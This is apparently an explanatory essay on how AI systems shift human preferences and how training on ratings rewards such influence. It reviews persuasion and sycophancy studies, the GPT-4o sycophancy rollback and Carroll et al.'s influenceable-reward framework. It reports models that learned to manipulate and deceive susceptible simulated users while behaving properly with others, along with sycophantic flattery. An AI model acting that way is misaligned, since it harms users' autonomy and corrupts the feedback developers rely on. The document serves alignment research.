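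A second experiment added a group who believed that only other people would encounter the AI. This group also rejected more unfair offers, so the motive was not just to earn more later. However, the stakes were tiny, since participants in the first experiment received only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. Turning down $3 could cost them at most 15 cents.

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), which covers five experiments, participants played again after learning that their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept rejecting unfair offers more often, which the researchers describe as a habit. This is evidence of a lasting change in behaviour, but these people may have valued fairness just as much at the start.

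In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), participants trained an AI that would later respond to proposals from them or from other people. Participants who would make these proposals themselves could have profited from teaching the AI to accept low offers, but they still rejected unfair ones. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely on intuition when they train AI, although someone who had thought carefully and wanted a fair AI would also have rejected unfair offers.

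Annotators in RLHF usually know that they are training a model. Their choices may therefore show how they think a model ought to behave, which can differ from what they would choose for themselves. A hospital that wants a model to follow its community's principles might welcome this, but it would mislead a developer trying to predict what users will like. People can also teach a system things its developer doesn't want. In 2016 Microsoft shut down Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter conversations, within 16 hours of its launch because users had deliberately trained it to be racist and sexist.

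### Showing people a model's answer

The influence is more direct when people see a model's judgement before they finalize their own. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They then saw a biased AI's answer and could change theirs. They changed about 33% of their answers when the AI disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed.

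The researchers had told participants that the AI was trained for the task, so participants had some reason to defer to it. But if a hospital displayed its software's ranking beside each pair of patients, it could not treat the coordinators' choices as an independent check on that ranking.

### Suggestions while people write

Writing assistants can suggest text that expresses an opinion, which the writer may then use. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant configured to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

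*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended the test with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the two experiments in detail. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some received suggestions favouring testing, each about 24 words long, which they could accept by pressing a key. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who wrote unaided. The effect was weaker among people who read the same arguments as a list before writing.

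The other experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who used the assistant shifted towards its bias, while the control group did not. Warning people about the bias beforehand, or telling them about it afterwards, made no difference. Science News reports in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that about three-quarters of the assistant's users called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

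Williams-Ceci and colleagues surveyed attitudes soon after the writing task, so the shift may not have lasted. Writers may have adjusted their answers to match what they had just written, inferred their opinion from it, or had the assistant's arguments fresh in mind. In the last case, their beliefs would have changed little, and the effect would probably fade as they recalled other arguments.

People can be steered even if they accept only suggestions they agree with. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which draws on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions, found that participants accepted suggestions this way, but could judge only the ideas that an opinionated assistant had offered. Suppose a hospital asks a coordinator who cares about both waiting time and dependents to write down her principles. If a writing assistant suggests sentences only about dependents, she may sincerely accept each one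 and submit a statement that never mentions waiting time.

Assistants also change how strongly people seem to hold their views. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Each then received an AI-generated version to edit until it reflected their opinion. Writers edited only 23% of these versions and preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases.

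More than 10,000 readers rated both sets of paragraphs without knowing which was which. Writers with AI help seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. Most writers had said they did not want to appear more extreme. But in a follow-up with 669 other writers, warning them about this did not make them edit more or make them less likely to prefer the AI's text.

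This can affect an objective even if nobody's beliefs change. A developer who builds a constitution from instructions that people wrote with a model's help would find more certainty in them than the same people would have expressed alone. Some of the AI paragraphs may have been more accurate, since the reason given for 52% of the choices in their favour was that they better reflected the writer's opinion. But all three models that Röttger and colleagues tested shifted impressions in the same direction, so pooling many people's texts would not cancel the effect. The distortion was roughly half as large when the model started from the writer's full paragraph as when it was given only a numerical rating of agreement.

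### Persuasion in conversation

In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, researchers tell a model to change someone's mind and measure how far it succeeds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was among the most persuasive models and moved opinions 11.8 points relative to a control group.

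Conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the model wrote. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. The comparison with the written message implies an initial effect of about 10 points, so roughly four points were left. These results are some of the best evidence that AI can durably change political attitudes, but they don't show whether people's deeper values changed.

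*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found in four preregistered experiments that models were more persuasive than expert humans. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both attitudes and behaviour, and found sizeable effects on behaviour. Measuring both is important because research in other fields has found that effects on attitudes and on behaviour don't always correspond.

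A field experiment had a very different result. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an assistant subtly promoted a position on universal basic income during ordinary use, which had little effect over eight weeks. In a separate survey experiment with 1,406 people, one open conversation about basic income shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone in the middle to about the 64th percentile.

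The stealth approach did shift views when the researchers paid other people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had an equivalent hidden instruction. An effect of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later. The result over eight weeks may have been weak because most everyday requests have little to do with basic income. By contrast, when a model is used for elicitation, the whole conversation is about the topic on which it might influence the person.

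Warnings seem to work better in conversations than in writing tools. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued with 2,144 Americans about economic policy. It persuaded people less if they had first read that its training data favoured the other party. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a general warning helped people resist persuasion. Perhaps people can resist an argument they recognise as coming from someone else, but not one they have worked into their own essay. No experiment cited here compares the two settings directly.

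### Changes in values

Three recent studies measured values or moral inclinations. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) randomly assigned 200 adults to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a comparison group. In each of three phases, participants read a dilemma, wrote advice and completed a values questionnaire. In the second phase, the three chatbot groups discussed the dilemma with their model before writing, while the comparison group read a fixed AI response. Talking with a model temporarily shifted people's priorities towards a personal focus, which in this kind of questionnaire means giving more importance to outcomes for oneself and less to outcomes for others. Because the comparison group also read AI advice, the shift came from the interaction and not from reading alone.

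In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), 124 people answered moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed 20 dilemmas with a model that favoured either following moral rules or producing the best consequences. The researchers measured their moral inclinations again two weeks after that. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report lasting effects in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*.

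The findings therefore conflict on how long such changes last, perhaps partly because the studies use different measures. People who read a model's arguments for particular answers to moral dilemmas may learn a way of solving dilemmas without changing what matters to them across their lives, which is what a general questionnaire measures.

### Flattery and the ratings it earns

Many models tend towards sycophancy, flattering or agreeing with users even when the users are wrong. This leaves people's opinions unchanged and may make them more confident. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied people who discussed their conflicts with other people with a model. Participants who talked to a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9% higher in quality than those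 of a less sycophantic model and trusted it more.

People still favour sycophantic models after trying alternatives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. When they chose which one to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging AI more often called its advice objective.

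These choices are poor evidence of which advice serves people better, though they may well be sincere and stable preferences about conversation. If the hospital let patients rate an assistant that discusses treatment, it could reward the assistant for agreeing with what the patients already thought.

### Disempowerment in everyday use

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment in three forms:

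- Reality distortion potential means that the model could lead a user to false beliefs, for example by confirming that neighbours are spying on them.
- Value judgement distortion potential means that the user hands moral judgements to the model, for example by asking it whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion potential means that the user hands over value-laden decisions or actions, for example by asking for the exact words of a message ending a relationship.

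One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation mild would be within one level of every human rating except severe. The screening step also missed about one in ten conversations with moderate or severe signs.

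Severe cases were rare. The most common form, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Users had mostly asked for the verdicts and scripts they received.

The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message they had sent. They found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%. They detected no actual distortion of value judgements, but it would show up in a single transcript only if the user mentioned it.

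To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three forms of disempowerment. The share was substantially below average where there were signs that value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, but above average where users had visibly adopted a false belief.

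The low ratings are partly a product of the method, because expressions of regret were among the signs the classifier looked for. They still show why the timing of ratings matters. In a hypothetical case, 100 people ask for a message ending a relationship, and 80 give it a thumbs up as soon as they read it. Within a week, 30 regret sending it, but only three return to the conversation to say so. A developer who trains on the ratings sees that the messages were popular but sees almost none of the regret.

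Asking for ratings a week later would help with those 30 people. It would help less with users who had adopted a conspiracy theory from a model. Most of them said they still believed it and expressed no regret, so they would have no reason to give the model a lower rating.

The ratings come from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how those users would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to others. The comparison shows that immediate approval can coexist with influence that people later regret, but not how often one leads to the other.

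### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered this problem when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

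Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals, a decision it later called wrong. In effect, it had used approval both to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked.

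Users disagree about sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT and found that about 9.5% expressed serious concern about the model validating harmful thoughts or poor decisions. Other users valued the model's support. A single average rating would hide this disagreement.

### Training on people's reactions

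The GPT-4o case involved many changes at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings. Williams and Carroll (2024) isolated that effect in a simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used reinforcement learning to train language models to get positive feedback from simulated users, some of whom were susceptible to manipulation. The models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

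Such targeting is hard to catch by reading samples. If 2% of conversations involve susceptible users, a developer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. The users in the experiment were simulated by language models, and the researchers had decided how they would respond to manipulation. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to find and exploit a weakness in feedback during training, but it doesn't show how common that weakness is among people.

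Later tests have used data from real people. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a reward model to 56,283 conversations so that it predicted how much each reply would change a person's belief. The persuading model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the shift in opinion with open models, but an average of only 0.6 points with commercial models. The shift produced by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. The researchers rewarded influence on purpose, so the result shows what such a reward can achieve but is not evidence that ordinary training includes one.

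Sharma and colleagues tested a more ordinary reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each and checked which ones the reward model favoured. Selecting replies by its scores did not much change the share that were disempowering. This is more reassuring than the raw thumbs data, but it also means that the reward model did little to filter out such replies. The grader was also inconsistent, sometimes grading the same advice differently depending on whether the reply added "but you know best".

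Developers can train against a particular kind of influence, but this lowers approval somewhat. Röttger and colleagues fitted reward models to readers' judgements and used them to choose AI paragraphs that made writers seem less extreme. This reduced the distortion, but writers accepted the resulting text less often. If a developer also rewarded acceptance, the two goals would conflict.

### Weighing the evidence

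Most of these studies are short. Participants in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), an experiment on how agreeable feedback affects confidence, took a median of 5.4 minutes to finish. The follow-ups described here that retested attitudes or moral inclinations came two weeks to a month after the conversation, but people may use an assistant for years. Repeated influence could accumulate, or people could get used to it and discount it. The eight-week field experiment is a reason not to assume it accumulates.

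A shift in opinion can also be an improvement. In the experiment on economic policy, ChatGPT was instructed to remain truthful and argued for the consensus among economists, so people who changed their minds may have learned something. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found that models persuaded best when told to supply facts and evidence. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so the size of a shift is not enough to tell whether someone learned something or was deceived.

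*DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes a way to separate the two. It compares how people's attitudes change after they discuss an issue with a model to how attitudes changed in earlier deliberative polls, where members of the public received balanced information and discussed an issue before answering again. A match would suggest that the model had an effect similar to informed discussion, but it would not prove that each person changed their mind for a good reason. The comparison also can't be made for questions on which nobody has held a deliberative poll.

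For the hospital, the distinction depends on why its coordinators changed their answers. If the software showed them accurate figures on how children fare when a parent dies, their answers may be better informed. If they gave more weight to parents only because parents kept appearing at the top of the list, their answers reflect the software's original setting.

### What influence does to a fitted objective

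Even modest influence can change an objective considerably. In the invented scoring rule used earlier, one dependent had a weight of 0.5 and one year of life gained had a weight of 0.1. If two patients differ only by one dependent, respondents choose the parent about 62% of the time. Suppose that influence raises this share by 10 percentage points, and that the effect on choices fades at the same rate as the effect on opinions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment:

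| When the hospital surveys its coordinators | Share choosing the parent | Fitted weight per dependent | Years of life that one dependent outweighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any influence | 62% | 0.5 | 5 |
| Straight after the influence | 72% | 0.94 | 9.4 |
| A month later, with four points left | 66% | 0.66 | 6.6 |

The random flips described earlier shrink weights towards zero, while influence from one system can push everyone's answers in the same direction, and a larger sample doesn't correct either error.

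Different kinds of influence cause different errors in the objective. When people know that they are training a model, the fitted objective reflects how they want it to behave, which may be stricter than how they behave themselves. A constitution drafted with a writing assistant can express more certainty than its contributors feel and omit considerations that the assistant never suggested. After a persuasive conversation with a model, the weights fitted to people's survey answers shift towards the model's position, and the size of the shift depends on how soon the survey follows.

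Ratings of flattering answers cause a different error, because they are judgements about the model itself. A reward model fitted to them learns to score agreement highly, even if no user has changed an opinion about anything else. If developers then train on those scores, the next model will agree more, and its ratings may look like confirmation that users wanted agreement all along.

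## Why training on changeable preferences can reward changing them

If a model is trained on people's ratings and can affect the preferences behind them, changing those preferences is one way for it to score higher, even if the developer doesn't want to change anyone's mind. Such a training objective creates an influence incentive. The strength of the incentive depends on whether the objective counts judgements people make before, while or after the model influences them.

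### The person as part of the environment

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a single reward function. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the best policy yields the most reward on average.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend this to people whose standards change, and call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process. They add the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates the model's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. An action can change the outside situation, the cognitive state or both, so the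 model needs

P(next situation, next cognitive state | situation, cognitive state, action)

Suppose a coordinator who favours waiting time gives one of the hospital assistant's drafts 3 out of 10. After a month of reading arguments for favouring parents, she would give the same draft 8. With a single fixed reward function, at least one of these scores must be wrong. In the dynamic version, both can be correct, and the assistant's output helps determine which one applies.

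Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from that person at that moment, so a good mood or a false belief can count as a change of reward function. This definition suits the study of training because a training algorithm can learn only from people's answers. But it also means an influence incentive need not involve anyone's deeper values.

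A person's possible standards often conflict over what the model should do. The problem is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by the person's standards in every cognitive state they could reach. Better measurement doesn't remove the ambiguity, because a developer who knew the coordinator's exact reward functions from before and after her month of reading would still have to decide which one to use.

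### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Each showing scores −100 by his original standard and +100 by his altered one. The original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later comes to like them, while the altered Bob always wants to see them. No policy satisfies both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

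Suppose developers train the system to maximise the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. The first time the system influences Bob, it loses 100 points because he still judges by his original preferences. Each later time, it earns 100. The table uses 10 points per step for doing nothing, which is the value in a second example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to this one.

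| Steps | Influence at every step, scored at the time | Do nothing | Influence at every step, scored by the original Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 | −200 |
| 3 | −100 + 200 = 100 | 30 | −300 |
| 10 | −100 + 900 = 800 | 100 | −1,000 |

Influencing the person gives a higher total reward from the third step onward. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible standards and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that maximises the scores given at the time will favour causing the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. This is because the initial loss of reward happens only once and the gain recurs.

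The scores don't show that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist, because that would require both versions of Bob to use the same scale. Comparisons can't establish this, since the absolute level of Bradley-Terry scores is arbitrary. If the original Bob's scores were all 100 points higher, he would make exactly the same choices, but doing nothing would give a reward of 110 per step and the first influence would give 0. Influencing him would then never produce more total reward than doing nothing, however many steps the system planned for.

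Ratings do record a level, but a rise may only mean that someone has become a more generous rater. In another of the paper's examples, the person in either cognitive state prefers the system to do nothing. Before the influence, doing nothing scores 5 and influencing scores 0. Afterwards, doing nothing scores 25 and influencing scores 20. Doing nothing for three steps earns 15 points, while influencing twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so the objective rewards influence that the person opposes in both states.

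### Holding to the original standard

One remedy is to score everything by the standard Bob had at the start. If he starts in his natural state, the highest-scoring policy is to leave him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer measures his preferences, it is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he then lost interest by chance, the system would score higher by drawing him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

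Measuring Bob's preferences again may not help, because once they are locked in, he will ask for more of the same. A developer also can't assume that the first measurement is free of influence, since many users will have spent years with recommendation systems or earlier models.

Lock-in can also prevent changes a person would otherwise have made. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on a user's initial preferences. If the user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot may encourage them even if he would later have questioned them.

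An objective fixed to people's original preferences can also reward changing those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximises his original ambition motivates him to become a poet and to remain one, although he now scores every step at −10.

### Eight notions of alignment

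Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which uses a different standard or combination of standards:

| Objective | Whose standard it uses | Influence it rewards | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Moving people to states in which they give higher scores | Converts Bob if it has three steps |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything before | Anything that wins approval in retrospect | Ignores earlier objections and converts Bob even in one step |
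| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Whatever serves the original aims | Locks Bob in, makes Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Whatever those standards favour | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no departure from their natural development | None | Forbids helpful influence and may allow little beyond inaction |
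| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Influence that pays at once | Favours clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One that the developer considers correct | Whatever that standard favours | Someone has to pick the standard |
| ParetoUD | All that the person could reach | Only influence that is no worse than inaction by every standard | Often allows only inaction |

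ParetoUD ("UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability") also rules out a policy if another acceptable policy is better by one standard and no worse by any other. It works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Whether still stuck, a cook or a teacher, Taylor would consider remaining stuck the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. For Bob, it allows only inaction.

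A hospital could use ParetoUD for an assistant that explains treatments, if patients would welcome the explanation whatever they went on to decide. It would be less useful for ranking patients, because a coordinator who favours waiting time would disagree about many pairs with her later self, who favours parents. The hospital would also have to decide what counts as inaction. Somebody must receive the kidney, so the natural baseline is whatever ranking the hospital used before, which may have shaped the coordinators' views.

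No formula based only on the scores can get every case right. The 10 points for doing nothing come from an example about Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants them even for times when she is tired. Her scores have the same structure as Bob's, so any rule that tells a system not to influence Bob also tells the trainer not to nudge Diana. Treating them differently requires a reason from outside the scores, such as a view about which changes are legitimate.

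*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adopts this framework and argues that influencing preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so developers should govern it instead of aiming for neutrality. The examples support the claim that influence can be good, since Taylor benefits by every standard. They are less helpful for deciding how to govern influence when the standards conflict.

### How far ahead the system plans

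Under the real-time objective, the system converts Bob only if it plans at least three steps ahead, so a shorter planning horizon looks like a simple safeguard. It rules out influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out. It can also remove the incentive to influence someone by leaving too little time to make up the reward lost at the start, as happens with Bob at two steps.

But a short horizon can also leave out the harm that influence does later. A recommendation system that maximises the next click will choose clickbait, because users lose trust only later. With a longer horizon, the best policy in Carroll and colleagues' version of this example is to show ordinary news until the final step and then switch to clickbait, because no future clicks remain to lose. A system that looks at least two steps ahead and replans after every step never reaches the final step of any plan,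 so it keeps showing news.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this worked. They warn that the same change could reward other strategies, such as encouraging habits that resemble addiction. It is still unclear whether real recommendation systems have learned such strategies. The right horizon therefore depends on which kinds of influence are possible in a given setting and when their negative effects appear.

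### Where RLHF fits

Standard RLHF corresponds to different objectives depending on what counts as a step. If each word or part of a word is a step, it resembles final reward, because the annotator judges the response after reading all of it, with the beliefs and impressions it has left. Flattery, a confident tone or the omission of awkward facts can therefore raise the score. If each complete response is a step, it resembles myopic reward, because the score for one response does not depend on later ones.

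Other ways of collecting feedback correspond to other objectives:

- If users rate every reply and the developer maximises the total over a conversation, the objective resembles real-time reward.
- If users rate the conversation once, at the end, it resembles final reward.
- If the developer learns a user's preferences beforehand and then trains on long simulated conversations, it resembles initial reward.

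If the hospital asked coordinators to rate the assistant once a month instead of after every draft, the ratings would reward the assistant for whatever the coordinators had come to approve of by the end of the month.

These correspondences are approximate. They depend on the record of each interaction revealing the person's cognitive state, on people in the same state responding to influence in the same way, and on training covering every state that users will be in. In ordinary RLHF, the annotator often took no part in the conversation. Training then rewards influence on the annotator, which may not work on the eventual user. The comparison with final reward also requires annotators to begin each response unaffected by the previous one.

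When these conditions fail, the reward model mixes judgements that different people made at different times. Carroll and colleagues think this mixture would probably reward some undesirable influence, because nobody designed it to balance one standard against another. This is plausible, but their examples are deliberately simple and cannot show how large the effect would be in a real model.

### A retraining loop

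Influence can enter an objective even if training never rewards it. The following illustration is constructed, with invented numbers. Put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that only waiting time should matter and 1 means that only dependents should. Users' average view is 0.2 and the model's position is 0.8. Talking to the model moves users a quarter of the way towards it, so they now state a view of

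0.2 + 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.35

The developer surveys them and trains the next model to match, at 0.35. What happens next depends on how much of the change lasts until the next round.

| Model's position after | Users return to 0.2 between rounds | Users keep 40% of the shift | The whole shift persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| First retraining | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Second retraining | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
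| Third retraining | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

If users return to their own view, each new model starts closer to it and has less effect on them, so the error shrinks by three-quarters every round. The middle column assumes users keep roughly the share of the persuasive effect that Hackenburg and colleagues still found after a month, and the model returns towards 0.2 more slowly. If the whole shift persists, users and model both stay at 0.35 and agree perfectly.

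Suppose instead that the developer never updated the model and the changes persisted. Users would move to 0.35, then 0.46, then 0.55, and eventually 0.8, where a survey would again find perfect agreement. Because users and model can agree completely at 0.2, 0.35 or 0.8, the developer cannot tell from agreement alone how far each moved toward the other. The developer also needs to know what users thought before they used the model, or what similar people who never used it think now.

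### Users who try to steer the system

So far, the users in these examples have reported their current views. Real users may also change their answers to get a better result, even when their preferences stay the same. The original Bob could claim that conspiracy theories are worth −10,000 to him so that training would no longer reward converting him. If the altered Bob could raise his own score in reply, the two could keep exaggerating indefinitely.

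Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested for such behaviour with a music player they had built. They analysed data from 657 of the 750 people they recruited. After a warm-up session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing. Participants in the likes group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as those in the listening-time group. All the songs in these sessions were chosen at random, so differences in the recommendations cannot explain the result.

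Some participants may just have been doing what the instructions seemed to ask. The experiment's other comparison is more informative because it didn't require telling participants which button to press. Half of them expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half believed the study was about the general population's taste in music. The two groups behaved differently on almost every measure.

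In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants reported acting strategically on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked so that they wouldn't be shown too much of it. Others kept separate accounts for different moods. A developer who treats such behaviour as a direct record of taste will misjudge what users like, and changing the algorithm can change the behaviour again.

Steering takes foresight. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models users who can decide whether to engage with something but not how long it then holds their attention. Suppose a tempting item is worth 8 to a user and a more useful one is worth 10, but the tempting one keeps her attention twice as long. An algorithm that maximises engagement will offer the tempting item unless she refuses it. Refusing costs her 8 now and gains her 2 at each later step.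 When other users' behaviour favours the tempting item, she will refuse only if her planning horizon is longer than

10 / (10 − 8) = 5 steps

If it is shorter, she accepts the tempting item and the algorithm effectively aligns her with its own objective. Shirali shows that a small, costly signal makes steering easier. If the user could click a button to show she isn't interested, at a cost of 1, the threshold in this example would fall to 3.5 steps. Shirali applies the same reasoning to a therapy chatbot that could hold users' attention by validating them while delaying their progress.

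Strategic users can help or harm others. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models users who distort their ratings to promote content for other people's benefit, and in this model nobody ends up worse off. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes users who adopted coded language because they thought a platform was wrongly removing posts about marginalised identities. But the hospital's patients all depend on the same ranking, whereas each user of a recommendation system gets a separate feed.

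For shared objectives, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single annotator who strategically misreports their preferences can badly distort the result of an existing RLHF method designed for people with different preferences. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. But without further assumptions, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, where k is the number of annotators. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, which states that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

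Their partial solution fits each annotator's weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and makes a cautious allowance for estimation error. Suppose five annotators' weights for a dependent are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the last annotator claims 3.0 instead, the average rises from 0.4 to 0.88, but the median stays at 0.4. The method is approximately strategyproof if the available policies let each feature vary independently. That may not hold for the hospital, where favouring parents also changes the typical age of the patients it treats. The median also gives no extra influence to someone who honestly cares far more than everyone else.

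### Does scoring single responses remove the incentive?

The main objection to this argument is that developers don't train language models the way the Bob example supposes. If RLHF scores one response at a time, it doesn't reward a model for making a user easier to please later. The model therefore has little incentive to give a response that gets a poor rating now but changes the user's preferences in a way that raises later ratings.

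This is a good argument against long-range planning, and some evidence fits it. When Sharma and colleagues used an ordinary reward model to select single replies, the share of disempowering replies hardly changed. But the argument doesn't cover replies that flatter or mislead a user and are rewarded immediately. The models that Williams and Carroll trained on simulated users' feedback reliably learned manipulative tactics, so feedback that people can be manipulated into giving is enough to create an incentive to manipulate them.

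Training on single choices can also produce long-range behaviour when the system is retrained repeatedly. In 2016 YouTube chose videos one at a time, based on how long it predicted the viewer's whole session would last. Carroll and colleagues show that if a developer repeatedly deploys such a system, measures the sessions and retrains the predictor, the system can converge on the same policy as one that plans the whole session. This requires accurate predictions and a fairly stable environment.

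Suppose video A holds a viewer for 10 minutes, after which she leaves. Video B holds her for 2 minutes but gives her a taste for similar videos. The first version of the recommender would follow B with a video that holds her for 5 minutes, so it predicts a 7-minute session for B and chooses A. Later data reveal a follow-up that would hold her for 30 minutes, which raises the prediction for B to 32 minutes, so the next version starts with B. Retraining has favoured the video that changes her taste, even though no version planned to change it.

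Longer tasks weaken the objection further if the reward depends on people's approval along the way or at the end. A model that advises a patient through months of treatment, and is rewarded for her satisfaction at the end, has both the time and the incentive to change what satisfies her. A model that spends a day writing software and is rewarded for passing automatic tests has no such incentive to influence anyone.

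The hospital could reward an assistant for slowly changing its users' preferences even if it trains the assistant only on single drafts. Suppose it trains three versions this way, gives each to a different group of coordinators, and after a year keeps the version whose users agree with it most. A version that gradually moved its coordinators toward its own ranking could beat one that matched their original views imperfectly but didn't change them.

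## Which preferences should count after a model has influenced them

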